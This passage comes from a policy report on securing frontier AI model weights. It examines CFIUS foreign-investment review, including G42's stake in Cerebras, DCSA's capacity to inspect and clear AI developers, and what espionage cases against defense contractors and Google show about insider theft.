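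Government-approved directors may not be enough to protect a developer's weights. In the $8.5 million case, the agreement had created a security director and a board committee, but the shareholders could still remove the people in those roles. In the $18 million case, the foreign buyer also agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, because the missing transfer could have given it access to the assets the agreement was meant to protect.

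CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalties. Its largest fine to date, $60 million, would still mean little to a frontier developer, since it is 0.2 percent of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026. The threat of reopening a deal and forcing the investor to sell is probably a stronger deterrent. The committee disclosed no penalties for 2025, although Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that it may still have imposed some.

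### G42's stake in Cerebras

Cerebras, a California company that designs unusually large AI chips, shows how investors can change a deal to avoid review. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 bought roughly 1 percent of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to TrendFlows, a technology site. G42 also became Cerebras's biggest customer. In September 2024, Cerebras filed to go public while G42 was planning to buy more shares.

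The two companies had voluntarily notified CFIUS that G42 would buy voting shares. By October 2024, the review had delayed the stock market listing, according to TensorFeed. Citing G42's past ties to China, critics in Washington feared that the Gulf company could pass on American AI technology that China cannot buy directly.

Cerebras and G42 then changed the purchase to nonvoting shares and asked to withdraw their notice. Cerebras said in its prospectus that CFIUS no longer needed to clear the deal, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, and the investment went ahead.

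The change to nonvoting shares worked because CFIUS looks at an investor's rights as well as the size of its stake. Giving G42 a board observer or confidential chip designs could still have made the deal reviewable. The companies therefore removed the legal reason for a review without settling whether G42 might pass technology to China.

The listing still took more than a year. Cerebras withdrew its registration in October 2025, citing market conditions. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported in December that G42 no longer appeared among Cerebras's investors, though it remained the company's biggest customer. Cerebras filed again in 2026 and raised $5.6 billion in May by selling 30 million shares at $185 each, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026).

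In its registration statement that month, Cerebras (2026) described a class of nonvoting shares that convert one for one into voting shares. It is unclear whether G42 holds any. A foreign investor that converted such shares would gain votes, which could lead CFIUS to reconsider the question of control.

G42 had influence over Cerebras as a customer as well as a shareholder. Customers in the United Arab Emirates, including G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, provided 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, according to UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026), a page promoting Emirati business. Customers that provide so much revenue can influence what a company builds and where it ships its products, even if they own no stock. CFIUS has no power to review an ordinary sales contract, but Cerebras would have had to disclose its reliance on Emirati customers if it had applied for a facility clearance.

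The public knows about this review because Cerebras described it to potential buyers while trying to sell shares. CFIUS's published documents do not show whether the committee has reviewed any foreign stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. With limited exceptions, the law requires the committee to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, and its public annual report does not identify the parties. A presidential order blocking an investment would be public, but a clearance, a security agreement or a withdrawn filing might not be.

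### A faster process for trusted investors

The America First Investment Policy also called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury began a pilot version, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025. The Treasury asked some of CFIUS's most frequent filers, from several countries, to complete a detailed questionnaire before they proposed a deal. CFIUS states on its program page that neither the pilot nor the full program will change the statutory process or which deals it can review.

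In February 2026 the Treasury published proposed eligibility criteria for public comment. The criteria focus on an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They do not formally limit the program to particular countries. Applicants would have to provide much more information than an ordinary filing requires, and Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk. In September an American official expected the program to start in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

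Gulf funds could benefit. Emirati investors filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, about as many as Japanese investors, so some should have a long enough record. They may find it harder to prove that they are independent of China. Officials could ask about G42's past business in China before trusting MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that G42 helped found.

Checking investors in advance speeds up only part of the review. CFIUS considers both the threat from the buyer and the vulnerability of the company it is buying into, and a questionnaire completed by an Abu Dhabi fund doesn't show how well Calder protects its weights. Officials would still have to work out what the fund could learn or influence at Calder, which may be the slowest part of the review for frontier AI.

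A few close allies already have a more generous exemption. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand do not have to make mandatory filings, and CFIUS cannot review their stakes unless those stakes could give them control. The exemption does not cover investors from Japan, Singapore or the Gulf states.

### One decision or continuing supervision

CFIUS decides on a transaction and then monitors any conditions it set, while the contractor program supervises a company for as long as it is cleared. The difference matters when the technology improves quickly. Suppose CFIUS approved the Japanese group's investment in Calder in 2023, when Calder's best model could do little harm. By 2026 a newer model might be able to break into power companies, but the safe harbor would generally prevent CFIUS from reopening the deal just because the stake had become more sensitive. If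 Calder were a cleared contractor, DCSA could revisit its foreign ownership arrangements as circumstances changed, but only to protect the government's information and contracts.

Each system also covers some foreign ties that the other does not. The table's column for the contractor program applies only to companies that hold or seek a clearance.

| Foreign tie | CFIUS | Contractor program |
|---|---|---|
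| Purely passive 9% stake | Cannot review it | Company reports it; a board resolution may be enough |
| Stake that grows in small steps | Can review a purchase only if it brings control or one of the three rights | Company reports significant changes |
| Customer that provides most of the revenue | Cannot review the sales | Company reports the customer |
| Loan | Usually cannot review it unless the lender gains rights like an owner's or the borrower is about to default | Company reports the debt |
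| Data center rented abroad | Usually has no deal to review | Company reports the contract, but the rules do not protect unclassified weights stored there |

CFIUS review is weak against investors who increase their holdings gradually, particularly once they have control. After CFIUS clears a deal that gives an investor direct control, it generally cannot review that investor's later purchases in the same company. If the investor has a smaller holding, an agreement can require it to get approval before increasing its stake or rights, but CFIUS can impose that condition only if it reviewed an earlier purchase.

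Investment funds create another gap. A foreign government can invest in an American venture fund that then buys shares in Calder. CFIUS cannot review this indirect stake if the government cannot control the fund and gets no technical information, board rights or say in Calder's decisions. Such an investor has little direct power over Calder, but it may have some influence if Calder wants more of its money.

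For model weights, the largest gap in foreign investment review is computing power abroad. CFIUS could act if a developer put an existing American business into a joint venture that a foreign partner would control. But if Calder only rents computers from its Gulf landlord, no foreigner acquires any part of an American business, so CFIUS has nothing to review, even if Calder copies its best model's weights onto those computers.

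## Whether the overseeing agency could take on frontier developers

If Congress extended the contractor program's rules to frontier developers, DCSA would be the obvious agency to enforce them. DCSA has about 15,000 federal and contract staff, but it spends most of its money on background checks. A GAO review found that only 479 people at the agency worked on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, and that it carries out less than 40 percent of required contractor inspections.

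### Security reviews and ratings

DCSA checks cleared companies mainly through security reviews. An industrial security representative, who is a general inspector, conducts the review. If the company keeps classified information on its own computers, a specialist examines those. One representative can review a small office with no classified material in a day, but a large site requires a team and more time.

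Pentagon policy calls for a review every 12 months at facilities that hold classified material or operate under a foreign ownership agreement, and every 18 months at other facilities. DCSA can hold a review earlier or later depending on the risk. Calder, the hypothetical developer with a Japanese director, would probably be on the 12-month schedule.

According to ISI Defense's *DCSA Security Review and Rating Process*, a vendor's summary, reviewers consider how well the company carries out the NISPOM rule, whether its leaders support security, how alert its employees are and how much it works with other security professionals. They then rate the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company rated satisfactory or better has 15 days to explain in writing how it has dealt with any vulnerabilities. Inspectors should complete a formal compliance review within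 120 days of a marginal rating and within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one. GAO reports how many reviews DCSA completed but not how many companies received each rating.

If the problems are serious enough, DCSA can invalidate the facility clearance while the company corrects them, and revoke it if the company won't or can't. Neither step would affect a developer's commercial business, so a law protecting model weights would need its own penalties.

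### A shortage of inspectors

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Industrial security field staff | Industrial security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | $163.2 million |

The numbers were low in 2021 and 2022 because DCSA monitored many companies remotely during the pandemic. In 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review, and DCSA reviewed 38 percent of them. GAO does not give the number due in 2025, but if it was about the same as in 2023, DCSA reviewed 48 percent that year. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities.

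In 2023 DCSA asked the Pentagon for more staff. Its preferred option would have added 436 field staff, more than doubling the number it had. The under secretary's office that supervises DCSA had not adopted any of the options by September 2025, and its officials told GAO that the request lacked supporting data. They were considering a bigger role for the military departments and longer intervals between reviews, which would bring DCSA closer to its target without more inspections. By August 2026 the Pentagon had reassigned some DCSA staff to industrial security and promised a plan for the remaining risk by the end of September 2027, according to GAO's update.

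DCSA's central office for low-risk sites had a staff of 11 civil servants and 47 contractors in June 2025. These sites hold no classified material and have no foreign ownership problem. All 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff criticized the office. Participants said it replied slowly to companies and that the facilities it oversees complied poorly. The office planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal year 2026, up from 100 the year before. A frontier developer whose cleared engineers worked only at government sites could be assigned to this office.

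DCSA's record-keeping software would also be poorly suited to a company that changes as often as a frontier developer. Industry representatives told GAO that the system accepts only one change to a company's details at a time, and that approval can take a year. A developer that raised money twice in a year could still be waiting for DCSA to process its first group of new investors when it needed to report the second. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on a replacement and finish it in fiscal year 2028.

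### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting has replaced the reinvestigations that cleared employees went through every few years until recently. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' employees would no longer need these reinvestigations and would instead update their questionnaire every five years. The agency retired the old investigations at the end of June, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council (PAC), which leads the government's vetting reforms.

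*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article for cleared job seekers, describes the new system as a combination of automated record checks, information from the employee's agency, and investigative steps triggered by a date or an event. The automated checks cover criminal, financial and terrorism databases and public records. DCSA is also phasing contractors' employees into Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds.

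A match produces an alert, which DCSA staff assess. If an alert needs follow-up, they contact the employee or open an investigation. At an advisory committee meeting in September 2026, contractors complained that this can take a long time and that DCSA gives them no expected date. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program. DCSA replied that it sometimes struggles to reach people, especially those who have changed jobs. Contractors asked it to involve the facility security officer earlier, who usually knows where the employee is. At a frontier developer, where researchers may change projects often, a slow alert could keep someone off important work for months.

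About a quarter of the people enrolled in continuous vetting work in industry. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives 948,000 industry enrollments and ClearanceJobs gives 984,000 from the same meeting, so one figure probably has two digits transposed. Either figure implies nearly four million people overall.

It is hard to tell what this monitoring has caught. PAC's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives the government's official measure, which is the number of alerts DCSA assesses and the share containing information it had not already learned from the employee or someone else. That can show whether vetting finds undisclosed debts and arrests, but not whether it finds spies. At the Department of Homeland Security, 92 percent of recent alerts were low-risk and 2 percent were high-risk, and a review took 13 days on average, Jamison reports. A researcher with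 no debts or arrests who copied model weights for a foreign government might never set off an alert.

The alerts also create work for investigators. DCSA's total investigation caseload fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then passed 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. PAC's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* attributes the rise to alerts that needed further inquiry. At the September meeting, DCSA official Tom Giancoli also cited higher demand for initial investigations since February.

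### The background investigation system

DCSA has spent years trying to replace the software behind these checks. The Defense Department began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016, the year after hackers stole the government's clearance files. The system is meant to serve most federal agencies and more than 13,000 industry organizations.

The department expected to finish NBIS in 2019. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee in February, describes repeated delays and finds the program's earlier cost estimate and schedules were unreliable. DCSA paused the program in early 2024 after missing several milestones. Its projected cost is $4.6 billion, and it will need another $2.2 billion through 2031, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*.

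The program has improved since the pause. GAO judged its 2025 cost estimate reliable but found that the department had still not analyzed which risks were most likely to delay the work. MeriTalk's *DCSA Acting Director Pledges NBIS Schedule by Spring* reports that DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, promised the subcommittee a detailed schedule by March or April. A frontier developer's employees would depend on this system for their clearances.

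### Waiting times

DCSA gave these averages for contractors' employees in September 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. Adjudication is the decision on whether to grant the clearance.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

In spring 2025, *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (Kyzer, 2025) reported that the wait for a Secret clearance had risen from 140 to 168 days. The newer total is much higher, partly because DCSA now averages all cases instead of reporting only the fastest 90 percent.

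Part of the backlog has also moved from investigation to adjudication. The number of contractor cases awaiting investigation fell from about 35,000 in late 2024 to 13,500 in February 2026, according to slides in ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Over the same period, the number awaiting adjudication rose from about 2,000 to 12,200, because investigators sent files on faster than adjudicators could decide them. Adjudicators' decisions are favorable in 98 percent of cases.

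The best recent evidence on facility clearances is a single case, Anthropic's, which took 18 months. Companies that want to do classified work on their own premises may also have to wait for secure facilities to be accredited. Industry members of the advisory committee said this took 12 to 18 months, largely because of a backlog at one accrediting organization. DCSA authorized classified computer systems much faster, in 64 days on average, within its 90-day limit.

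Politics can also interrupt the clearance process. When government funding lapsed in autumn 2025, DCSA limited new facility clearances to exceptional cases, and the sponsoring agency had to send a letter from a senior official explaining the compelling need.

### Faster clearances and the Bridge Program

DCSA has designed a faster facility clearance process for startups with venture capital funding. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said in September 2026 that these companies were getting clearances five to six times faster (Vincent 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). DCSA now handles the requirements for staff, premises and infrastructure at the same time instead of one after another, and uses AI to sort and prioritize cases.

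Moore did not say how many days the old process took. If it took 18 months, as Anthropic's did, a cut of that size would bring it down to three or four months. But a large frontier developer may not save as much time. The agency would have to examine its foreign investors, overseas data centers and unusual governance, and handling other steps in parallel does not shorten that work.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military adopt commercial technology, is trying to fix the sponsorship problem. Under its Bridge Program, launched in August 2026, a company with useful technology can apply for a small prototype contract. The unit will then sponsor the company for a facility clearance and, if DCSA approves, hold that clearance for it for more than a year. This lets the company join classified discussions about the military's needs before winning a major contract.

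The largest AI developers already have government customers who could sponsor them, so Bridge matters to them mainly as a precedent for an agency sponsoring a company early, largely so that the two can talk. An agency might sponsor a developer so that the developer's security staff could read classified reports about attempts to steal model weights, though the agency would still have to show a legitimate government need.

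DCSA also uses AI in background checks on individuals. An official described having it make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Particular steps may have gone from months to hours, but the average Top Secret case still took eight months in September.

### The load from five developers

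Suppose the rules covered five developers with 5,000 employees each. DCSA's workload would depend mostly on how many of those employees needed a clearance. In the table, everyone who needs a clearance applies in the same year. The prices are the 2026 rates in Jones's *NISPOM in 2026*, $735 for a Secret investigation and $6,240 for a Top Secret one. The last column compares the number of applicants with the 25,700 contractor cases awaiting investigation or adjudication in February 2026.

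| Who needs a clearance | People | Cost at Secret | Cost at Top Secret | Compared with the February 2026 backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key managers, security staff and government teams (200 per developer) | 1,000 | $0.7 million | $6 million | 4% |
| Everyone with access to weights or important methods (1,000 per developer) | 5,000 | $4 million | $31 million | 19% |
| All staff | 25,000 | $18 million | $156 million | 97% |

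The middle row fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess that thousands of people across the industry had access to important secrets. The bottom row is too high an estimate for ordinary clearances because many researchers are not US citizens, but a law could require equally thorough checks on noncitizens. Investigating people who grew up abroad would also take longer than average.

Even the most expensive option would cost little compared with a frontier developer's funding rounds, so money would not be the obstacle. But clearing everyone at once would nearly double the backlog and delay clearances for other contractors' staff, including people working on weapons and satellites. Spreading the applications over three years and starting with the employees who work most closely with the model weights would avoid most of that. Once cleared, the 25,000 people would increase industry's enrollment in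 continuous vetting by less than 3 percent.

The number of sites also looks small. If each developer had 13 offices and data centers, DCSA would gain 65 facilities, about half a percent more than it has now. Inspecting them properly would take a larger share of its staff. If six specialists spent three weeks at each site every year, the work would occupy about 29 full-time inspectors, or 9 percent of the present field staff. DCSA could probably hire that many people if Congress funded the positions, but finding people with the right skills would be harder.

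### Inspecting a training cluster

New industrial security representatives learn the program's requirements and DCSA's procedures, first in a classroom and then in the field. A more advanced course for the specialists who examine classified computers was still being designed in March 2026. Neither job currently requires judging how a company protects an AI model while training it.

In September 2025, DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record from its inspections of contractors. About 71 percent concerned written procedures, training and briefings, decisions about who may see classified information, or reporting. Only 11 percent concerned computer security.

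Much of this experience would still be useful at a frontier developer. Someone has to check that the company knows who can reach its weights, removes access when people change jobs and follows up on suspicious behavior. DCSA's inspectors have also seen security programs that exist mostly on paper, so they might recognize a developer with an impressive policy and no real monitoring. One inspector told GAO about a company of five people whose insider threat program was "we look at each other and that's it." Others described self-inspections that companies had "pencil whipped."

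To get a classified system authorized, a contractor documents its security controls and a DCSA specialist checks them. This process suits a fairly stable network with a known list of users. But a training cluster contains thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and researchers keep changing the software that runs on them. The cluster saves copies of the weights during training, and the finished model then has to reach commercial data centers that serve customers over the internet. An inspector would need to judge whether an engineer could hide a copy of the weights in ordinary network traffic, or whether tampered software could send them out without an insider's help.

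Inspectors would also need a standard to apply. RAND researchers compared 126 safeguards for model weights and found that some important ones had no detailed standard. Without one, DCSA might fall back on what it knows how to measure. A developer could then earn a superior rating for its staff training records and visitor logs while a serious flaw in its computing cluster went unnoticed.

DCSA could hire its own experts, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects, which pay far more. A better option is to divide the work. DCSA would vet employees, review foreign ownership and inspect premises, while technical specialists from the NSA or an independent laboratory would try to extract the weights from the cluster. The two teams would have to share what they found. DCSA might consider an alert about an administrator's sudden debts minor, and the technical team might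 take an unusual file transfer for a mistake, unless someone noticed that both involved the same person.

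## How well the program has stopped espionage

A larger and better-trained DCSA would help frontier developers only if the rules it enforces keep secrets from foreign spies. Foreign governments have obtained a great deal of American military technology from contractors, and several people went to prison for stealing it. But much of what they took was never classified, so most of the program's rules did not protect it. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how well clearances and approved computers protect classified files, though they are better evidence about the risks to a developer that holds a facility clearance and keeps its model weights unclassified.

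### Classified files taken by a cleared insider

In 2013 Edward Snowden worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. He copied a huge number of classified files, many of them Top Secret, and gave some to journalists, which is what the program is most directly meant to prevent. The House Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had begun copying files about a year earlier, while working for another contractor. Investigators had rechecked his background in 2011 and renewed his clearance.

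Snowden's employer, Booz Allen, had little chance to catch him because he took the files from government computers at a government site. A DCSA inspector at Booz Allen's offices would have seen nothing wrong. The need-to-know safeguard failed because his technical privileges let him reach far more than his job required. An administrator of model weights could have similarly excessive access.

The theft became known because Snowden chose to disclose it. Someone who copied the same files for a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, and the agency might have taken years to notice.

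### Sensitive data that was not classified

Chi Mak, an engineer at the California defense contractor Power Paragon, collected information for China on the Navy's current and future warships. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), contacts in China sent him lists of the subjects they wanted, including research on nuclear-powered submarines. They told him to attend seminars and compile what he learned. The FBI and the Navy's criminal investigators were already working on the case when agents at Los Angeles airport found an encrypted disk in his brother's luggage in October 2005.

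A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of conspiracy, attempted export violations, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to investigators. He was sentenced to 293 months in prison. The data concerned quiet propulsion for submarines and carried a marking that barred foreigners from seeing it, but it was not officially classified. The news agency Trend reported that prosecutors did not charge him with espionage for that reason. Mak was an American citizen with a Secret clearance, so he had passed the program's background check. Export law covered the files on the disk and was the basis for the main charges, but the program's rules on storing and carrying classified documents did not apply to them.

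During the Mak investigation, agents found a letter that pointed to a second engineer, Dongfan Chung. They watched him and found documents hidden between newspaper pages in his trash, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Boeing Engineer Spied for China for 30 Yrs*. When they searched his house in September 2006, they found more than 300,000 pages from Boeing and other companies, covering the Space Shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the B-1 bomber and the F-15 fighter. Chung had worked for Boeing and Rockwell for over 40 years, Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Chung* (2011) notes, and had spied for about 30 of them.

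Chung had held a Secret clearance too. The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011) lists six counts under the Economic Espionage Act, a trade secrets law, along with conspiracy and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The Justice Department (2012) described his sentence of more than 15 years as long. The program's document controls did not apply to unclassified company papers, but its personnel rules did apply to Chung and failed for decades to reveal that he was working for China. He might not have been caught if Mak's contacts had been more careful with their letters.

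Both men worked before the program had some of its present defenses. Contractors have had to run insider threat programs only since 2016, and the government has since introduced continuous vetting. The case of a man who began spying in the 1970s is therefore not a fair test of today's rules.

The case of Peter Williams is a fairer test of the program. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris that develops software for breaking into computers and phones. Over three years he stole eight components of that software and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts with the broker included further payments for technical support. His employer, which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as a cleared defense contractor, lost $35 million. Prosecutors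 said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced in February 2026. The Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day, CyberScoop reported. Neither charge required prosecutors to show that the software was classified. As an Australian, Williams could not hold an ordinary American clearance, but he ran the business and had access to its products. He spent the proceeds on a house, jewelry, watches and expensive vacations, the kind of spending an insider threat program should detect. The Justice Department credits the FBI's Baltimore office with the investigation but does not explain what alerted the office.

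The Williams case is probably the closest of the contractor cases to a theft of model weights. Williams took compact, valuable software from his employer, which could not get the copies back. The company's facility clearance failed to protect the software over three years, even though its customers were governments that cared a great deal about where the software went. Williams was also a senior executive, and a developer that vets mainly engineers could miss someone like him.

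In a more recent case, Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in Southern California, stole trade secrets about technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The technology was intended for the government, but prosecutors again relied on trade secret law.

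Vetting employees would not have stopped Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, or the two hackers in China he worked with, because none of them worked for the companies they stole from. Between 2008 and 2014 they broke into the networks of Boeing and other contractors and took data on the C-17 transport plane and two fighter jets. Su told the hackers which people and files to target. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack the companies and to export military data illegally, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The stolen data was on ordinary business networks, and DCSA authorizes only a contractor's classified systems.

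### Losses through suppliers

A main contractor can follow every rule and still have its designs stolen through a smaller company. In 2016 hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, including information about the F-35 fighter and the P-8 patrol plane, from an Australian aerospace firm with roughly 50 employees. The firm was a subcontractor several levels below the big manufacturers. Australian officials said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified.

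The American program would not have covered a similar firm in Ohio that machined brackets from unclassified drawings. For model weights, the Pentagon's separate cybersecurity rules for sensitive unclassified data are in some ways a closer precedent than the NISPOM rule. They apply to the kind of data that Mak and Su's partners took, and they can also cover small suppliers that handle it.

Frontier developers depend on suppliers too. A developer may run its models in another company's data centers and give outside testers access before a release. If the law protected model weights only on the developer's own premises, a spy could try to steal them from the cloud provider.

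### What suspicious contact reports measure

DCSA's annual count of suspicious contacts is the closest thing to a regular measure of spying on contractors. Cleared companies report these contacts to DCSA, whose analysts review them and publish the patterns.

In the latest edition of its report, released in January 2026, DCSA (2026) found that the most common method was sending a résumé to a cleared company, which accounted for 28 percent of reported attempts. A foreign intelligence service that places an applicant gets an insider, and even an interview may reveal what a company is working on. Another 21 percent involved experts, often through offers of paid consulting, and 16 percent exploited business dealings such as partnerships and supply contracts. Thirty-two percent of the approaches came by email. The technologies collectors most wanted included aeronautic systems and software. East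 Asia and the Pacific, the region that includes China, accounted for 43 percent of incidents.

DCSA describes this as a significant shift from purely technical attacks toward human ones. The figures support that less than they appear to, because they count only what contractors notice and report. Recruiters are trained to report résumés from unlikely applicants, but a good hacker leaves nothing for employees to notice, and employees who are already spying don't report themselves. If contractors became better at spotting odd applications, or hackers became better at hiding, résumés' share of the reports would rise without any shift in the methods foreign services used. The regional shares have a similar weakness, because staff who have been warned about China will probably look harder at a message from Shanghai than at one from a friendlier country.

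The totals are also hard to compare over time because the published figures count different things. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counted 6,026 reports from about 13,000 facilities in fiscal year 2018. It included only incidents that DCSA judged at least as likely as not to involve someone seeking unauthorized access or trying to compromise an employee. HSToday gives nearly 24,000 for 2021, but that figure includes every report the agency received, and analysts judged only "thousands" of them to be of real concern.

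The total rose to over 26,000 the next year, an 8 percent increase according to GovConExec. Some of the increase could have come from the wider reporting duties that contractors had to meet from August 2021.

Even a perfect count of approaches would not show how many succeeded, and a company that reports none may still have suffered a serious loss. The reports do help DCSA warn other companies. A recruiter may see only one strange résumé, but DCSA can see that the same applicant wrote to thirty companies and warn the others. AI developers outside the program have no equivalent duty to report, so the rest may never learn of an approach to one of them.

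DCSA's figures on security violations have a similar limit, because most of the 815 on record in fiscal year 2025 were data spills, which can happen without a spy. GAO found that contractors and officials had closed about 70 percent of them by September 2025, but that rate measures how promptly companies resolve known mistakes.

### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding's case is an example of espionage at an AI developer whose designs fall outside the program. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages did not contain model weights, but they described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors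 into a supercomputer for training large AI models.

During those months, while still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. Google detected the theft and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024.

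In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and promised to help China's computing infrastructure catch up with the rest of the world. But Chhabria found no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer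 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September, a court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

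Contractor-style rules would have made this theft harder if they had covered Google's designs. The citizenship rule would have kept Ding away from the files unless the company obtained an exception. But it would also have excluded honest Chinese engineers, and it would not have stopped Mak, who was a citizen. A duty to report foreign business ties would target the risk more precisely. Ding would have had to disclose his Chinese companies or lie about them, and investigators could have discovered the lie. An insider threat program might then have connected his undeclared startup with his large uploads before he was ready to leave.

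### What the known cases can show

Known cases can't show whether Google catches spies faster than cleared defense contractors do, because they include only thieves who were caught. Ding was indicted less than two years after his first upload, while Williams stole from a cleared contractor for three years and Chung spied for about 30. Google did better on those figures, but another Google employee may have been copying designs since 2015 without being detected, and the comparison would omit that case.

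The program's failure rate can't be calculated reliably because no one knows how many spies go undetected. Nearly a million people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting. If one in 10,000 of them were spying, there would be almost 100 spies. If courts convicted five spies in a decade, the program might have caught all five that existed, or it might have missed 95 out of 100. Better detection can also make a program look worse, because it leads to more convictions.

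Prosecution records also leave out some of the spies whom investigators find. The government may decide that a trial would reveal too much, or it may quietly remove a suspect's access and monitor who contacts them. Sometimes an outside source exposes a spy whom ordinary security missed. Julius Rosenberg took the proximity fuse from Emerson Radio during the Second World War, and investigators caught him in 1950 partly because American codebreakers had learned to read old Soviet cables. Such discoveries can reveal failures years later, but they depend on luck and can't provide an annual count of spies.

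DCSA believes it misses a good deal. According to GAO, the agency warned in a 2024 overview of the program that a shortage of staff and tools created opportunities for adversaries "to operate undetected" at classified industrial sites. When it requested more inspectors in 2023, it included projections of the violations and threats that extra reviews would uncover. Those projections deserve some caution because the agency was asking for money. But it has better information than its critics, and apart from seeking funds it had no obvious reason to publicize what it misses.

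A fair test would also need a comparison group of similar companies that held the same secrets, faced the same foreign intelligence services and did not follow the program's rules. No such group exists, because a company cannot lawfully receive classified contracts without joining. Cleared contractors attract more spies than most firms, so even a high rate of theft would not prove that clearances increase theft. RAND's researchers lacked the data to compare how well different security regimes work.

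The cases show that a clearance does not guarantee loyalty, and that a company's membership in the program does not protect valuable information the program leaves out. They do not show how well the program keeps secrets overall, because the number of thieves who escaped is unknown. Critics who cite Chung's 300,000 pages as proof that the program cannot keep secrets are therefore claiming too much, as are supporters who cite the secrets that have apparently stayed safe.

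### Deterrence, detection and prosecution

Defenders of the program can reply that it should not be judged by whether it prevents every theft. Clearances may also discourage people from spying and help the government find and punish those who do. These benefits are all plausible, but the cases support some better than others.

Deterrence is the hardest to observe because its successes leave no court records. A person with large hidden debts or a relationship with a foreign official may never apply for a cleared job, and a cleared employee who knows that the government checks bank and police records may turn down an approach. Judge Cormac Carney, who sentenced both Mak and Chung, hoped that long prison terms would also discourage China. He wrote of "a strong deterrent to the PRC" in Mak's case, and later said that he wanted to use Chung's sentence to tell China to "stop sending your spies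 here". DCSA's reports suggest that foreign services are still trying, but they may be trying less often, or with less success, than they otherwise would.

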